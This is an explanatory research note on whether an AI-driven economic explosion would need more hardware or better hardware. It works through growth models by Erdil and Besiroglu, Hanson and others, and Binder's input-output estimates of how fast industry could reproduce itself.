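# More hardware or better hardware: which would an AI-driven economic explosion need?

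## What is the difference between more hardware and better hardware?

An AI-driven economic explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems and robots do the work that people do now and world output grows many times faster than its present rate of about 3% a year. Researchers who have studied the idea with growth models disagree about how likely it is, and part of the disagreement is about machines. AI runs on computer chips and acts on the physical world through robots, factories, mines and power plants, so an explosion would need far more work from all of these. An economy can get that work from more hardware, by building more machines of the kinds it already has, or from better hardware, by improving the machines so that each does more with the same energy and money.

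Hardware quantity means the number of chips, robots, factories, mines and power plants in use, at a given quality. Hardware efficiency means how much computation a chip delivers per joule of energy or per dollar. Physics limits how efficient ordinary chips can become, while the number of chips depends on how much energy, material and building capacity an economy can gather. Which limit matters more depends on whether an explosion would need better chips or could come from more chips of the same quality.

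### Effective compute

Engineers count computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP: single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of steps a second. What an AI system can do depends on that number and on how well its software uses the steps. Researchers combine the two in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = number of chips × computation per chip × software efficiency

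Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses nearly the same breakdown, into chip production, chip technology and software. The research note examines how much room each factor has left to grow.

The number of chips means the number installed and switched on. It rises as factories make more chips and builders provide the data centers and power supplies to run them.

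Computation per chip is the FLOP/s that one chip delivers. Manufacturers publish a rating, but according to *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, this is a theoretical maximum, and most of the computation that forecasters count in their models goes unused. A chip sits idle while it waits for numbers from memory or from other chips. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of forum posts on forecasting, also says that a chip's performance is more than its FLOP/s.

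Software efficiency is the amount of useful result per arithmetic step. Forethought includes training algorithms, refinements that developers add after training, and synthetic training data in this category. If a new training method reaches the same ability with half as many arithmetic steps, effective compute doubles, just as it would with twice as many chips.

Because the factors multiply, effective compute can grow even if one of them stands still. If chips stopped improving but their number rose tenfold and software became ten times as efficient, effective compute would still rise a hundredfold. *Trends in machine learning hardware*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, attributes a decade of advances largely to greater computation, as developers moved from a few chips to massive supercomputers. It gives the performance of the hardware a modest part. *Estimating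 efficiency improvements in LLM pre training* suggests that software efficiency and computing resources have been growing at roughly similar speeds, at least for the training of language models, so software may have mattered about as much as the added computing.

### Computation per chip, per joule and per dollar

"Better hardware" can mean more computation per chip, per joule, or per dollar, and these measures do not always rise together. Suppose a chip draws 500 watts (500 joules a second) and performs 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 10¹³ FLOP per joule. If the manufacturer joins two of these chips in one package and sells it as a single chip, the new chip draws 1,000 watts and performs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Computation per chip has doubled, but computation per joule has not changed, and neither has computation per dollar if the package costs twice as much. A thousand of the new chips contain the same hardware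 as two thousand of the old ones. Some or all of an advertised jump in performance from one chip to the next can therefore come from putting more hardware in each chip.

The way round this is to pair each measure of efficiency with the matching measure of quantity:

- chips × FLOP/s per chip
- watts × FLOP per joule
- dollars spent on chips × FLOP/s per dollar

Multiplying the two measures in any one row gives the same total, the FLOP/s of the whole stock. Forethought uses FLOP per joule because it measures growth in chip production by the energy available to run chips. *Transformative AI and Compute* uses FLOP/s per dollar and multiplies it by spending and algorithmic efficiency.

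Computation per joule and computation per dollar can also change independently. If chip sellers cut their profit margins, computation per dollar goes up, but each chip uses as much electricity as before. An operator who runs chips slower, at a lower voltage, usually gets more computation from each joule but less from each dollar of equipment. Moore's law, as Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* states it, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip for the same price doubled about every two years, whereas Koomey's law is about computations per joule. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review written at Epoch AI, used a figure of around 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a year for each dollar of machine-learning hardware. Which measure matters more depends on what is scarce. For example, a company with plenty of money but no grid connection cares more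 about computation per joule.

### Ten data centres, or one with better chips

A data centre that draws 1 gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, could run a million chips at 1 kilowatt each if all the power reached the chips. At 10¹³ FLOP per joule, the round figure that Forethought gives for current hardware, those chips would together perform 10²² FLOP/s. Erdil and Besiroglu adopt a best guess of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the human brain. On that guess, the site would match ten million brains in raw computation, but it would do the work of ten million people only if its software used that computation as efficiently as brains do.

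Suppose the owner of a data center wants ten times as much computing. The owner could build nine more data centers like it, which would raise hardware quantity tenfold, or replace its chips with ones that do ten times as much computing per joule, which would raise hardware efficiency tenfold.

| | One site now | Ten such sites | One site, chips ten times as energy-efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 10²² FLOP/s | 10²³ FLOP/s | 10²³ FLOP/s |
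| Power | 1 gigawatt | 10 gigawatts | 1 gigawatt |
| Electricity in a year | 8.8 terawatt-hours | 88 terawatt-hours | 8.8 terawatt-hours |
| Chips | 1 million | 10 million | 1 million, all new |
| Buildings, cooling, grid connections | one set | ten sets | the existing set |

The difference in electricity also creates a difference in materials, which the table only partly shows. Ten sites need nine more gigawatts of generating capacity, and so need steel, copper and concrete for power plants as well as for data centres. Switching to better chips requires a million replacements, and perhaps new production lines to make them, but no new power plant.

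Building time is harder to compare. Ten sites can be built in about the time that one takes if suppliers can deliver ten sets of chips, transformers and turbines at once. If suppliers can equip only one site at a time, either the ten sites take ten times as long as one, or the suppliers must first expand their own factories. Replacing the chips in an existing hall may be fairly quick, but someone has to invent the better chip first. As an illustration rather than a forecast, a tenfold gain in energy efficiency would take about 6.6 years if efficiency doubled every two years, the pace that Moore's law gives for transistors at a constant price.

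An owner could also do both. Ten sites with the better chips would perform 10²⁴ FLOP/s on 10 gigawatts. Or the owner could use the better chips to do the original amount of computing on a tenth of a gigawatt. But the owner cannot count on repeating the efficiency gain, because each further tenfold gain needs new engineering and brings chips closer to the physical ceiling. Expanding from ten sites to a hundred requires no discovery if enough power and materials are available.

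### Robots, factories and mines

The distinction also applies to machines that do not compute. Building a second factory from the same drawings as the first increases quantity, while a redesign that lets the first factory make twice as many robots from the same machines, energy and materials improves quality. FLOP per joule can't measure the quality of such machines. The natural substitute is how much a machine produces relative to what it takes to make and run, which for a mine might be tonnes of metal per joule.

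Robots show why the difference matters for growth, because they could build more robots. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on how quickly AI and robots could expand industry, argues that if robot technology stays constant, the number of robots grows at a constant rate, leaving aside resource shortages. If robots become twice as easy to make, the growth rate doubles. Suppose a fleet of robots and its factories take two years to double. A thousand robots would become two thousand in that time, and a million would become two million. The larger fleet builds more robots but also needs more to double, so the doubling time stays the same. If each robot took half as much work to make, the fleet would double every year instead.

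### Two senses of explosive growth

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as an increase of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the total output of the world economy. Erdil and Besiroglu also require output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, which rules out recoveries from a slump. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 60 and it climbed back to 90 the next year, output would have grown 50% that year, but the world would still be poorer than before the disaster.

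At 30% a year, an economy doubles in about 2.6 years and is almost fourteen times as large after a decade. At 3%, it doubles in about 23 years and grows by roughly a third in a decade. Some people use "explosion" to mean much faster growth. The writer Magnus Vinding points out in *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* that an economy that doubled every other month would grow by 6,300% a year, so evidence that 30% is possible does little to show that such rates are.

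The 30% threshold does not determine what happens to the growth rate afterwards. An economy might reach 30% and stay there, in which case output would double every 2.6 years. This would be ordinary exponential growth, where the increase in output is proportional to output itself, but with a steeper curve than today's.

The growth rate might instead keep rising. Erdil and Besiroglu describe this case, called hyperbolic growth, with the equation dY/dt ∼ Y^c, where Y is output, dY/dt is its rate of increase, and c is greater than 1. If c is 2, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 2.6 years, the next would take 1.3 years and the one after that about eight months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into a little over five years. No real economy could grow that way indefinitely, so the equation can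 describe growth only until some limit slows it.

An economy could in principle grow at a fast, steady rate by copying the machines it already has, if it can make the copies cheaply and quickly enough. But copying alone does not make growth accelerate, as the robot fleet example shows. Acceleration requires increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input more than doubles output. Increasing returns usually come from invention, because a larger economy does more research and a new idea can raise productivity everywhere at once. The inventions might be better chips, but they might equally be better software or better ways of running a factory.

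### Accumulable inputs and full automation

Whether building more of the same machines can speed up growth depends on the other inputs that production needs. Economists call an input accumulable if an economy can increase it by reinvesting output. Machines and buildings are accumulable, since a firm can spend this year's profit on a second production line, but land is not.

Davidson argues that human labour was accumulable over most of the last 10,000 years, along with capital and technology, because greater output led to a larger population. The demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as countries grew richer, broke that link. A rich country today cannot double its workforce after a year of strong growth, and a child born this year will not be a skilled engineer for at least two decades. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* describes labour as probably the only key input that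 cannot readily grow with the economy, and gives this as part of the reason fast growth is unlikely without automation.

A standard formula shows how strongly a fixed workforce holds output back. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

where L is labour, K is capital (machines and buildings) and A stands for the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1, so the formula has constant returns to scale: doubling both labour and capital doubles output. If capital doubles and labour stays the same, output rises by only 23%, because 2^0.3 is about 1.23. Even ten times the capital would merely double output. Most of the new machines would stand around without enough people to work with them.

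Full automation, meaning that AI and robots can do every task that production needs, removes this brake. L in the formula then includes machines, so an economy can build workers as it builds anything else, and doubling the stock of chips, robots and factories doubles output. But Aghion and colleagues, whose work Erdil and Besiroglu summarise, showed that a few essential tasks that resist automation can limit growth even when machines do nearly everything else. Epoch AI thinks that leaving a quarter of all tasks to people could plausibly prevent explosive growth, if the automated tasks are worth little without the others.

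In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* and again in the later post, Vinding (2021) doubts that even full automation would make growth explode. He thinks an explosion in output would need an explosion in hardware, and chips are approaching their physical limits. A commenter on the later post replied that the amount of hardware could explode instead, through far more chip factories and mines, along with more efficient software. The commenter argued that limits on each chip's efficiency would then matter little.

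## Can more hardware of fixed quality cause explosive growth?

A growth model can test the commenter's argument by holding technology constant and letting the economy build as many chips and machines as it can afford. Erdil and Besiroglu did this and found that output could grow by 30% a year with no improvement in hardware, provided the chips are already cheap enough for the work they do. Hardware efficiency therefore matters even if it never improves, because its level determines whether the economy can copy hardware fast enough for explosive growth.

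### Growth with fixed technology

Erdil and Besiroglu use their formula Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3 again, this time holding the level of technology, A, constant. Y is output in dollars a year, K is capital in dollars, and L is the number of workers. An AI system that does as much work as an average person counts as one worker.

The economy saves a share s of its output and spends it on new capital. A fraction f of the savings buys AI workers at a price p each, and the rest buys machines. The price is a one-off payment for computing hardware, so it resembles the cost of a machine more than a yearly wage. Leaving wear and tear aside, each year brings

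new AI workers = s × f × Y / p

new machines = s × (1 − f) × Y

In the long run, AI workers far outnumber people, and growth is fastest when f is 0.7, the same as the exponent on labour. The economy then owns about 43 cents' worth of machines for every dollar's worth of AI workers. Putting that ratio into the formula for Y gives

output per dollar of capital = 0.54 × A / p^0.7

where capital includes both AI workers and machines. Returns to scale are constant, so output grows at the same rate as capital, and capital grows by whatever the economy saves. The growth rate g is therefore the saving share times output per dollar of capital:

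g = 0.54 × A × s / p^0.7

To find A, Erdil and Besiroglu use figures for the United States in 2019: output of $20 trillion, 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital. These imply that A is about 2,337, and so g = 1,262 × s / p^0.7. Requiring g to be at least 0.3 and solving for the price gives their condition for explosive growth:

p ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

If each AI worker costs $15,000, the economy must save about 20% of its output. That share rises to 100% at $150,000 and falls to about 4% at $1,500.

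In the $15,000 case, growth comes from the high output per dollar of capital. Each AI worker uses about $6,400 of machines, bringing the total capital to $21,400, and produces about $32,400 of output a year with them. That is about $1.50 per dollar of capital, so reinvesting a fifth of output adds 30 cents to each dollar of capital a year. In the American economy of 2019, a dollar of capital yielded about 29 cents, so reinvesting a fifth would add less than 6 cents, with no extra workers to run the new machines.

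As with the robot fleet, the growth rate stays constant. With continuous compounding, a rate of 0.3 doubles output every 2.3 years, however large the economy becomes.

### What does an AI worker cost?

Erdil and Besiroglu get the $15,000 price by dividing the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10²² FLOP a year, by the 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP that a dollar of hardware performs in a year. The brain figure is Joseph Carlsmith's best guess from 2020, and the division again assumes software as efficient as the brain.

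The hardware figure rests on the H100, the leading data-centre chip of 2023, which cost around $30,000 and was rated at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for low-precision arithmetic. If it runs at 40% of that rating, it does the work of 1.6 brains, which comes to nearly $19,000 per brain before rounding. Erdil and Besiroglu also mention a $30,000 energy bill over three years, but their rounded figure fits the price of the chip alone. Adding the bill would double the cost and raise the required saving rate to about 38%. A bill that large is unlikely, because a chip that draws 1 kilowatt for three years uses about 26,000 kilowatt-hours, which cost $2,600 at ten cents each.

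The brain estimate matters much more. At 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, towards the high end of Carlsmith's range, an AI worker would cost $150,000, and Erdil and Besiroglu concede that explosive growth looks unlikely at that price. They expect the cost to fall, because they estimate that computing prices halve roughly every 2.5 years. If that trend held from 2023 to 2026, the cost per AI worker would have fallen from $15,000 to about $6,500, and the required saving rate from 20% to 11%. On the high brain estimate, the cost would be $65,000 and the saving rate 56%. These figures are extrapolated from the trend, and buyers in a shortage may pay far more than it implies. The model also leaves out the effect of demand on price.

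| Cost per AI worker | One way to arrive at it | Saving rate needed for 30% growth | Same, if 30% of capital wears out each year | Doubling time of output at 20% saving, no wear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 2023 prices, high brain estimate | 100% | impossible | 12 years |
| $15,000 | 2023 prices, best guess | 20% | 40% | 2.3 years |
| $6,500 | price trend to 2026, best guess | 11% | 22% | 15 months |
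| $1,500 | 2023 prices, software ten times as efficient | 4% | 8% | 5–6 months |

A tenfold fall in cost makes growth five times as fast, because 10^0.7 is about 5. So the economy in the last row grows 25 times as fast as the one in the first, although neither improves its chips after the start. Better software has the same effect as cheaper chips here. Erdil and Besiroglu see no reason to think the brain is the best possible way to turn computation into ability, and add that developers could train one excellent AI worker and copy it, which they can't do with a human.

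The cost above covers only computing, however, and robots would add to it. Erdil and Besiroglu cite about $100,000 for an industrial spot-welding system. If every AI worker needed a robot at that price, the cost would be $115,000 and the saving rate 83%. Plenty of work needs no robot, and mass production could make robots much cheaper, but for physical work the price of the robot may matter more than that of the chip.

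### Wear, delays and equipment

The basic calculation treats wear and obsolescence as negligible, but Erdil and Besiroglu's own cost estimate assumes that a chip lasts three years, so about a third of the stock must be replaced each year. They calculate that if all capital lost 30% of its value each year, the economy would have to save 40% instead of 20%. Some East Asian economies have saved that much, so the result still holds, but 40% is probably the better estimate of the saving rate needed if an AI worker costs $15,000.

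Investment also takes time to become working capital. Erdil and Besiroglu show that a lag of about three years cuts the growth rate in this example by nearly 40%, from 30% to about 19%. They regard this as small next to the other uncertainties, and it may be on its own, but lags and wear compound each other. Including both in the same equations raises the required saving rate to about 80% at $15,000 per AI worker, and to about 45% at $6,500.

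The weakest point may be the amount of equipment that each AI worker needs. An American worker in 2019 had about $390,000 of capital, and the AI worker in the example has $6,400. Under the formula, this sixtyfold reduction lowers output per worker only from $111,000 to $32,400. But the formula fits economies in which workers have far more equipment, and there is little reason to trust it so far outside that range. Adding workers who think well can't make up for some missing equipment, such as a crane on a construction site.

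Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. It is 1 in the formula above and 0 if workers and machines must come in fixed proportions. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates between 0.45 and 0.87 for capital and labour in the United States. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same 2019 figures, an economy that saved 20% and bought AI workers at $15,000 would grow by about 11% a year, and it would have to save 53% to reach explosive growth. Even if AI workers were free, it would have to save about 32%, because machines would then absorb all the savings. If each AI worker needed as much equipment as an American worker has now, growth would be below 6%. That case is too pessimistic, since much of today's capital is houses and offices that AI workers would not use. Still, cheap chips would not be enough for explosive growth if the machines around them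 stayed expensive.

The model also leaves out the supply of chips. If the United States had saved 20% of its 2019 output and spent it all on AI workers at $15,000 each, it would have bought about 270 million of them in the first year. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most 100 million. An order that size would push up the price long before manufacturers could fill it. The condition therefore describes what an economy could afford at constant prices, not how fast industry could deliver the hardware. Erdil and Besiroglu do not strongly endorse the calculation, given how much it simplifies.

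### Models in which computing sets the pace

Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024) also find that full automation leads to fast growth, which they derive from the growth of computing. In *Hardware and Software*, they divide production into physical action and instructions, both of which are necessary. They call everything that performs the action "hardware", including muscles, machines and computers, and everything that supplies the instructions "software", including human thought. Once AI can do all the thinking, instructions are no longer scarce, because a program can run on every available computer at almost no extra cost. Output then grows in proportion to the stock of machines, and in the long run its growth rate equals that of computing capacity.

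Growiec and colleagues put this rate at 20–30% a year, based on the historical pace of Moore's law. That range only just reaches the threshold for explosive growth, and it doesn't isolate the effect of adding more hardware of the same quality. They count a machine that performs more computations with the same energy as an addition to the capital stock, so the historical rate reflects both more chips and better ones. The rate was also observed in an economy run by people, not predicted by the model. Their paper also reports that the world's general-purpose computing capacity grew by 58% a year from the 1980s, which would give a very different forecast.

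In the more recent *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) keep the 20–30% range and assume that energy and other equipment will not hold growth back. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) also finds that once computers can do all valuable work, output becomes proportional to computing and labour, so growth depends on how fast computing expands.

Better hardware plays a much larger role in an older model, from Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). Its production formula has exponents of 0.25 for labour, 0.02 for ordinary computers and 0.5 for other capital. These add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70%. Hanson assumed that general technology improves by 1% a year and that the price of computers halves every two years. Without machine intelligence, output grows by 4.3% a year. When machines can replace human workers,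 growth rises to 45% a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months.

Nearly all of that growth comes from falling computer prices. If prices stayed constant, Hanson's equation would give growth of about 4% even with machine intelligence, all of it from improvements in general technology. More hardware alone cannot sustain growth in his model, because each expansion yields less than the one before. Hanson assumed diminishing returns to keep his estimate conservative, and acknowledged that growth theory often favours constant or increasing returns. His disagreement with Erdil and Besiroglu over whether an explosion needs better hardware thus comes mostly from different assumptions about returns to scale.

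### Must returns to scale be exactly constant?

Samuel Hammond objects to this assumption in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). He points out that in models of this type, growth eventually fades if the exponent on all accumulable inputs together is even slightly below 1, while output accelerates towards infinity if it is slightly above 1. Nobody can measure the exponent precisely enough to know that it is 1, so Hammond considers explosive growth a product of the mathematics.

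He is right about the distant future, but growth can stay fast for a long time before then. Suppose the exponent is 0.9, so output is proportional to K^0.9, where K now stands for AI workers and machines together. The growth rate of K is then proportional to K^0.9 / K, or K^−0.1. After a tenfold expansion, growth is at 79% of its original rate, and after a thousandfold expansion it is at about 50%. An economy that started at 60% a year would stay above 30% for the roughly 15 years this thousandfold expansion would take. One that started at exactly 30% would drop below the 30% threshold at once, though it would still be growing by 15% a year after a thousandfold expansion.

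The further the total exponent falls below 1, the more growth slows as the economy expands. With Hanson's total of 0.77, growth falls to a fifth of its initial rate over a thousandfold expansion, and with an exponent of 0.5 it falls to about 3%. The usual argument that returns fall only slightly short of constant is that a second copy of every factory, machine and worker should produce as much as the first. Land and energy are the obvious inputs that an economy can't copy so freely.

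Hammond doubts that replication would hold for labour. He cites Qatar, where an almost unlimited supply of migrants has made each additional worker worth very little to employers. But in the economy Erdil and Besiroglu describe, equipment grows in step with the number of workers, and the value of another worker falls much faster when equipment is fixed. Qatar is therefore better evidence for the worry about equipment per worker than for a general law of diminishing returns.

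### Would people be richer?

If the world's population doubled and every new person had a job and equipment, output might double, but the average person would be no better off. Erdil and Besiroglu raise this as a problem for their own model. AI workers do not buy consumer goods, so unless their upkeep counts as consumption, all the extra output has to go to a human population that is hardly growing, as either consumption or investment. Economic growth would then require each person to consume vastly more, without the new kinds of goods that technical progress normally brings.

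Erdil and Besiroglu reply that a great deal of such growth is possible with existing products. Most people live far below the standard of the richest households in their own country, and raising everyone to that standard would multiply output many times over with no new technology. This reply is convincing for the first decade of 30% growth, when output rises almost fourteenfold. After two decades, though, output would be about 190 times today's level, and it is hard to see what people would do with that much more of the same goods. Erdil and Besiroglu accept part of the objection and think explosive growth would be significantly harder if AI could not speed up research.

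Hammond adds that a day has only 24 hours, so even a rich collector cannot really use all his cars. Hammond also argues that if the owners of capital spent their whole income on building more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. The second argument counts heavily against the $150,000 case, in which the economy has to reinvest everything. At a saving rate of 20% or 40%, most output still goes to consumers, but they might not want it. Consumer demand matters less if the buyer is a government building weapons or an AI developer building data centres, although such growth might do little for living standards.

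Total output could explode while someone who lived on wages alone became poorer. In Hanson's model, wages fall as fast as computer prices do, and people grow richer only if they keep their share of the capital. Restrepo finds that wages approach the cost of the computing needed to do the same work, while labour's share of income goes to zero. Wages also fall in Erdil and Besiroglu's example, where an additional worker, human or AI, adds about $23,000 a year to output, compared with about $78,000 in the economy of 2019.

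### Tasks that machines cannot do

Everything so far assumes full automation. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure how much the essential tasks that Aghion and Jones warned about would hold back growth. They treat production as a chain of tasks, each of which people or machines can perform. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so abundant output on one task makes up poorly for scarcity on another. They call the scarce tasks weak links.

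They estimate that machine productivity has grown at least 5 percentage points a year faster than the other sources of productivity combined. Yet if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, almost all their productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, even with machines improving as fast as they did. Improvements on tasks that machines already performed added little because the remaining tasks limited overall productivity.

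Jones and Tonetti then project the model forward, with automation spreading through both production and research. Growth rises gradually for at least 75 years, reaching 5% a year or more. Output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. In one version, machines eventually do every task and output explodes, while in another, people permanently keep a small set of tasks and growth eventually slows to the rate at which human productivity improves. The two versions look very similar for the first 75 years.

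The draft carries a warning that these figures will change, and its estimates of how much work machines have taken over come from queries to ChatGPT. More importantly, the projection extends the historical pattern of gradual automation, so it gives little idea of what would happen if AI that could do nearly every job arrived within a few years. It is better evidence that explosive growth would require sudden and almost complete automation than that explosive growth cannot happen.

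Erdil and Besiroglu also considered incomplete automation. If people keep a fraction of the tasks and machines do a practically unlimited amount of work on the rest, all workers can move to the tasks that remain. With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises by a factor of one over the square of that fraction, which is a hundredfold if people keep a tenth of the tasks and sixteenfold if they keep a quarter. Output then reaches a ceiling, so growth is explosive only if the rise is fast. To average at least 30% a year, a hundredfold rise must take less than about 18 years and a sixteenfold rise less than about 11. That much machine work would also require a lot of hardware. If AI increased the work done on each task only tenfold, output could rise no more than tenfold, however many tasks machines took over.

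Growth also depends on which tasks people keep. Restrepo separates work that is essential for growth from supplementary work that the economy can expand without. In his model, people may keep some supplementary work forever without slowing growth. In a variant of Hanson's model, some jobs remain exclusively human because customers want to be served by a person, and the economy still doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. But if the remaining work is essential, as Growiec and colleagues assume in their scenarios of partial automation, it stays the bottleneck however much computing is available. Neither ten times as many chips nor chips ten times as efficient would then do much for growth.

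## How fast could factories, mines and power plants reproduce themselves?

The growth models above add up the dollar value of all machines and buildings and treat the total as a single quantity called capital. But building a robot takes steel, making steel takes a mill, ore and electricity, and each of these requires machines built in other factories. An economy without human workers can grow only as fast as this whole chain can reproduce itself.

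In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used American industrial statistics to estimate how fast industry could reproduce itself. He assumes that AI and robots do all the work and that nothing else about production improves. Every new factory is a copy of one that existed in 2017, so the estimate covers only growth in the quantity of hardware. He finds that industry could double in about a year if it put everything it made into its own expansion.

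### Input-output tables

An input-output table, a method the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, records what each industry buys from every other industry. It might show how much electricity goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium, and how much aluminium goes into a dollar's worth of aircraft. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis builds these tables from a survey of businesses that the Census Bureau runs every five years, and the latest tables cover 2017. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns. In 1945 Leontief projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that he came within a couple of percentage points.

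The tables give each product a fixed recipe. A steel mill that doubles its output needs twice the ore, electricity and equipment, and it can't replace missing machines with extra workers. This assumption is strict, but it keeps every industry's equipment per unit of output at today's level. That avoids a weakness of Erdil and Besiroglu's model, in which each AI worker had only a sixtieth of the equipment that an American worker has now.

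### The von Neumann growth rate

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which an economy with fixed recipes can grow if it reinvests everything. An economy with two goods is enough to show the idea. Suppose it makes only steel and machines, and each machine can do one of two jobs:

- in a steel mill, it makes 10 tonnes of steel a year
- in a machine shop, it turns 10 tonnes of steel into one new machine a year

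With 100 machines, the best split is 50 making steel and 50 building machines. The first 50 make 500 tonnes of steel, which the other 50 turn into 50 new machines. If 60 machines made steel, the remaining 40 would build only 40 new machines and leave 200 tonnes unused. If 40 made steel, the other 60 would have only enough steel to build 40. If 10 of the original 100 machines wear out during the year, the economy with the best split ends the year with 140 machines. Its von Neumann growth rate is therefore 40% a year, and this rate doesn't depend on how many machines it starts with.

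A balance equation gives the same answer. To build m machines a year, the economy needs 10m tonnes of steel, so m machines must work in the mills and another m in the shops, which makes 2m in total. The new machines have to cover both growth, at a rate g, and wear, at 10%:

m = (g + 0.1) × 2m

Dividing both sides by 2m gives 0.5 = g + 0.1, so g is 0.4. For hundreds of goods the equation becomes

x = A x + D x + g B x

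where x lists the output of every industry. The tables A, D and B hold the materials, the replacements for worn-out capital and the capital itself that each industry needs per unit of output. A computer then looks for the mix of industries in which everything grows in step and g is as large as possible.

Binder's rates compound continuously, since new machines start building more machines as soon as they are ready. At a rate of 0.4, output doubles in about 1.7 years (0.693 / 0.4) and grows by 49% in one year. The threshold for explosive growth, 30% a year, is equivalent to a continuous rate of about 0.26.

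### What the American tables imply

Binder uses tables for 398 industries and adds two more industries, one that builds robots and one that runs data centres. Together they have about $34 trillion of capital, including $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power utilities. This total excludes houses because they do not help make machines.

In his main case, a robot costs $30,000. At $30 an hour, a robot that works nearly around the clock does about $260,000 worth of work in a year, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. The $30,000 is a guess at the price under mass production. Most humanoid robots now cost far more, but they use much the same kinds of parts as cars.

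For computing, Binder uses the same estimate of the brain's processing speed as Erdil and Besiroglu, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A server with eight H100 chips costs $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply. He estimates it can replace about 130 people, because people work only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. That comes to $3,300 per worker, compared with $15,000 in Erdil and Besiroglu's example. Binder's figure is probably too low, because it assumes the chips run at nearly their full rated speed, while Erdil and Besiroglu assumed 40%.

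The results depend on these costs and on how many hours a week the plants run:

| How hard plants run | Growth rate if labour is free | With robots and computing at main-case cost | With both at ten times that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Flat out within existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Around the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
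| Every hour of the year | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

Binder's baseline is the main-case growth rate for plants that run around the clock, which is 0.788 per year before rounding. At that rate, output doubles in ten and a half months.

The earlier estimate was lower, with growth below 6% if each AI worker needed as much equipment as an American worker has now, partly because it assumed that only a fifth of output was reinvested. Reinvesting all of it would bring growth to about 29%. The earlier estimate also assumed that the economy had to reproduce $70 trillion of capital, much of it houses, whereas Binder counts $34 trillion, and that factories ran only during human working hours.

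In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would make up 17% of output, compared with about 1% in America today, and construction would make up nearly 20%, compared with under 5%. Robots would account for only 1.4% and data centres for 0.5%, so even free labour would raise the baseline growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.85 a year. Badly underestimating the cost of robots and data centres would still matter. Binder writes that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly, but in his own table it cuts the rate from 0.79 to 0.46, and output then takes a year and a half to double.

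American industry does not seem unusual. Binder repeated the calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser data and assuming that labour is free and plants run as they do now. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures he distrusts, the rates range from 0.39 for Germany to 0.68 for France, with the United States at 0.54. He could not find reliable data for China but expects a somewhat higher rate there, because Chinese industry uses more labour and less equipment.

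### Construction delays

So far each new factory starts work the moment its parts exist. A simple formula shows what happens if it has to wait. Suppose every dollar of working capital produces k dollars of new capital a year, and new capital takes t years to come into use. The capital that starts work today was ordered t years ago, when the economy was smaller. If the economy grows at rate g, it was smaller by a factor of e^(−g t), and so

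g = k × e^(−g t)

Because g appears on both sides, the equation is easiest to solve by trial. With k = 0.8, close to Binder's baseline, and a delay of two years, setting g to 0.3 makes the right-hand side 0.44, so 0.3 is too low. Setting g to 0.4 makes it 0.36, so 0.4 is too high. The two sides nearly match at 0.38. The economy then doubles in 1.8 years, compared with a little under 0.9 years without the delay.

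| Delay | Growth rate g, if k = 0.8 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 10 months |
| 3 months | 0.68 | 12 months |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 17 months |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 22 months |
| 5 years | 0.24 | 35 months |

Growth falls below the explosive threshold only when the delay exceeds about four years. Long delays also reduce the benefit of more productive factories. With a two-year delay, doubling k to 1.6 raises the growth rate only from 0.38 to 0.54.

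The delay in the formula is about half the time it takes to build a factory, because builders use materials gradually and the average beam or pipe sits idle for only about half the construction period. Most factories take one to two years to build, so the delay is usually six months to a year, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

Binder adds separate delays for buildings and equipment to the full model. With about six months for buildings and a little over one month for equipment, the baseline drops from 0.79 to between 0.63 and 0.68, depending on the version of the model. With two years for buildings and six months for equipment, it drops to 0.46. The 0.68 comes from a later version with a different delay for each industry. In that version, permits take no time and builders match the fastest pace anyone has demonstrated, which is optimistic for mines and power lines, where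 permits can take longer than construction.

### Will the ore run out?

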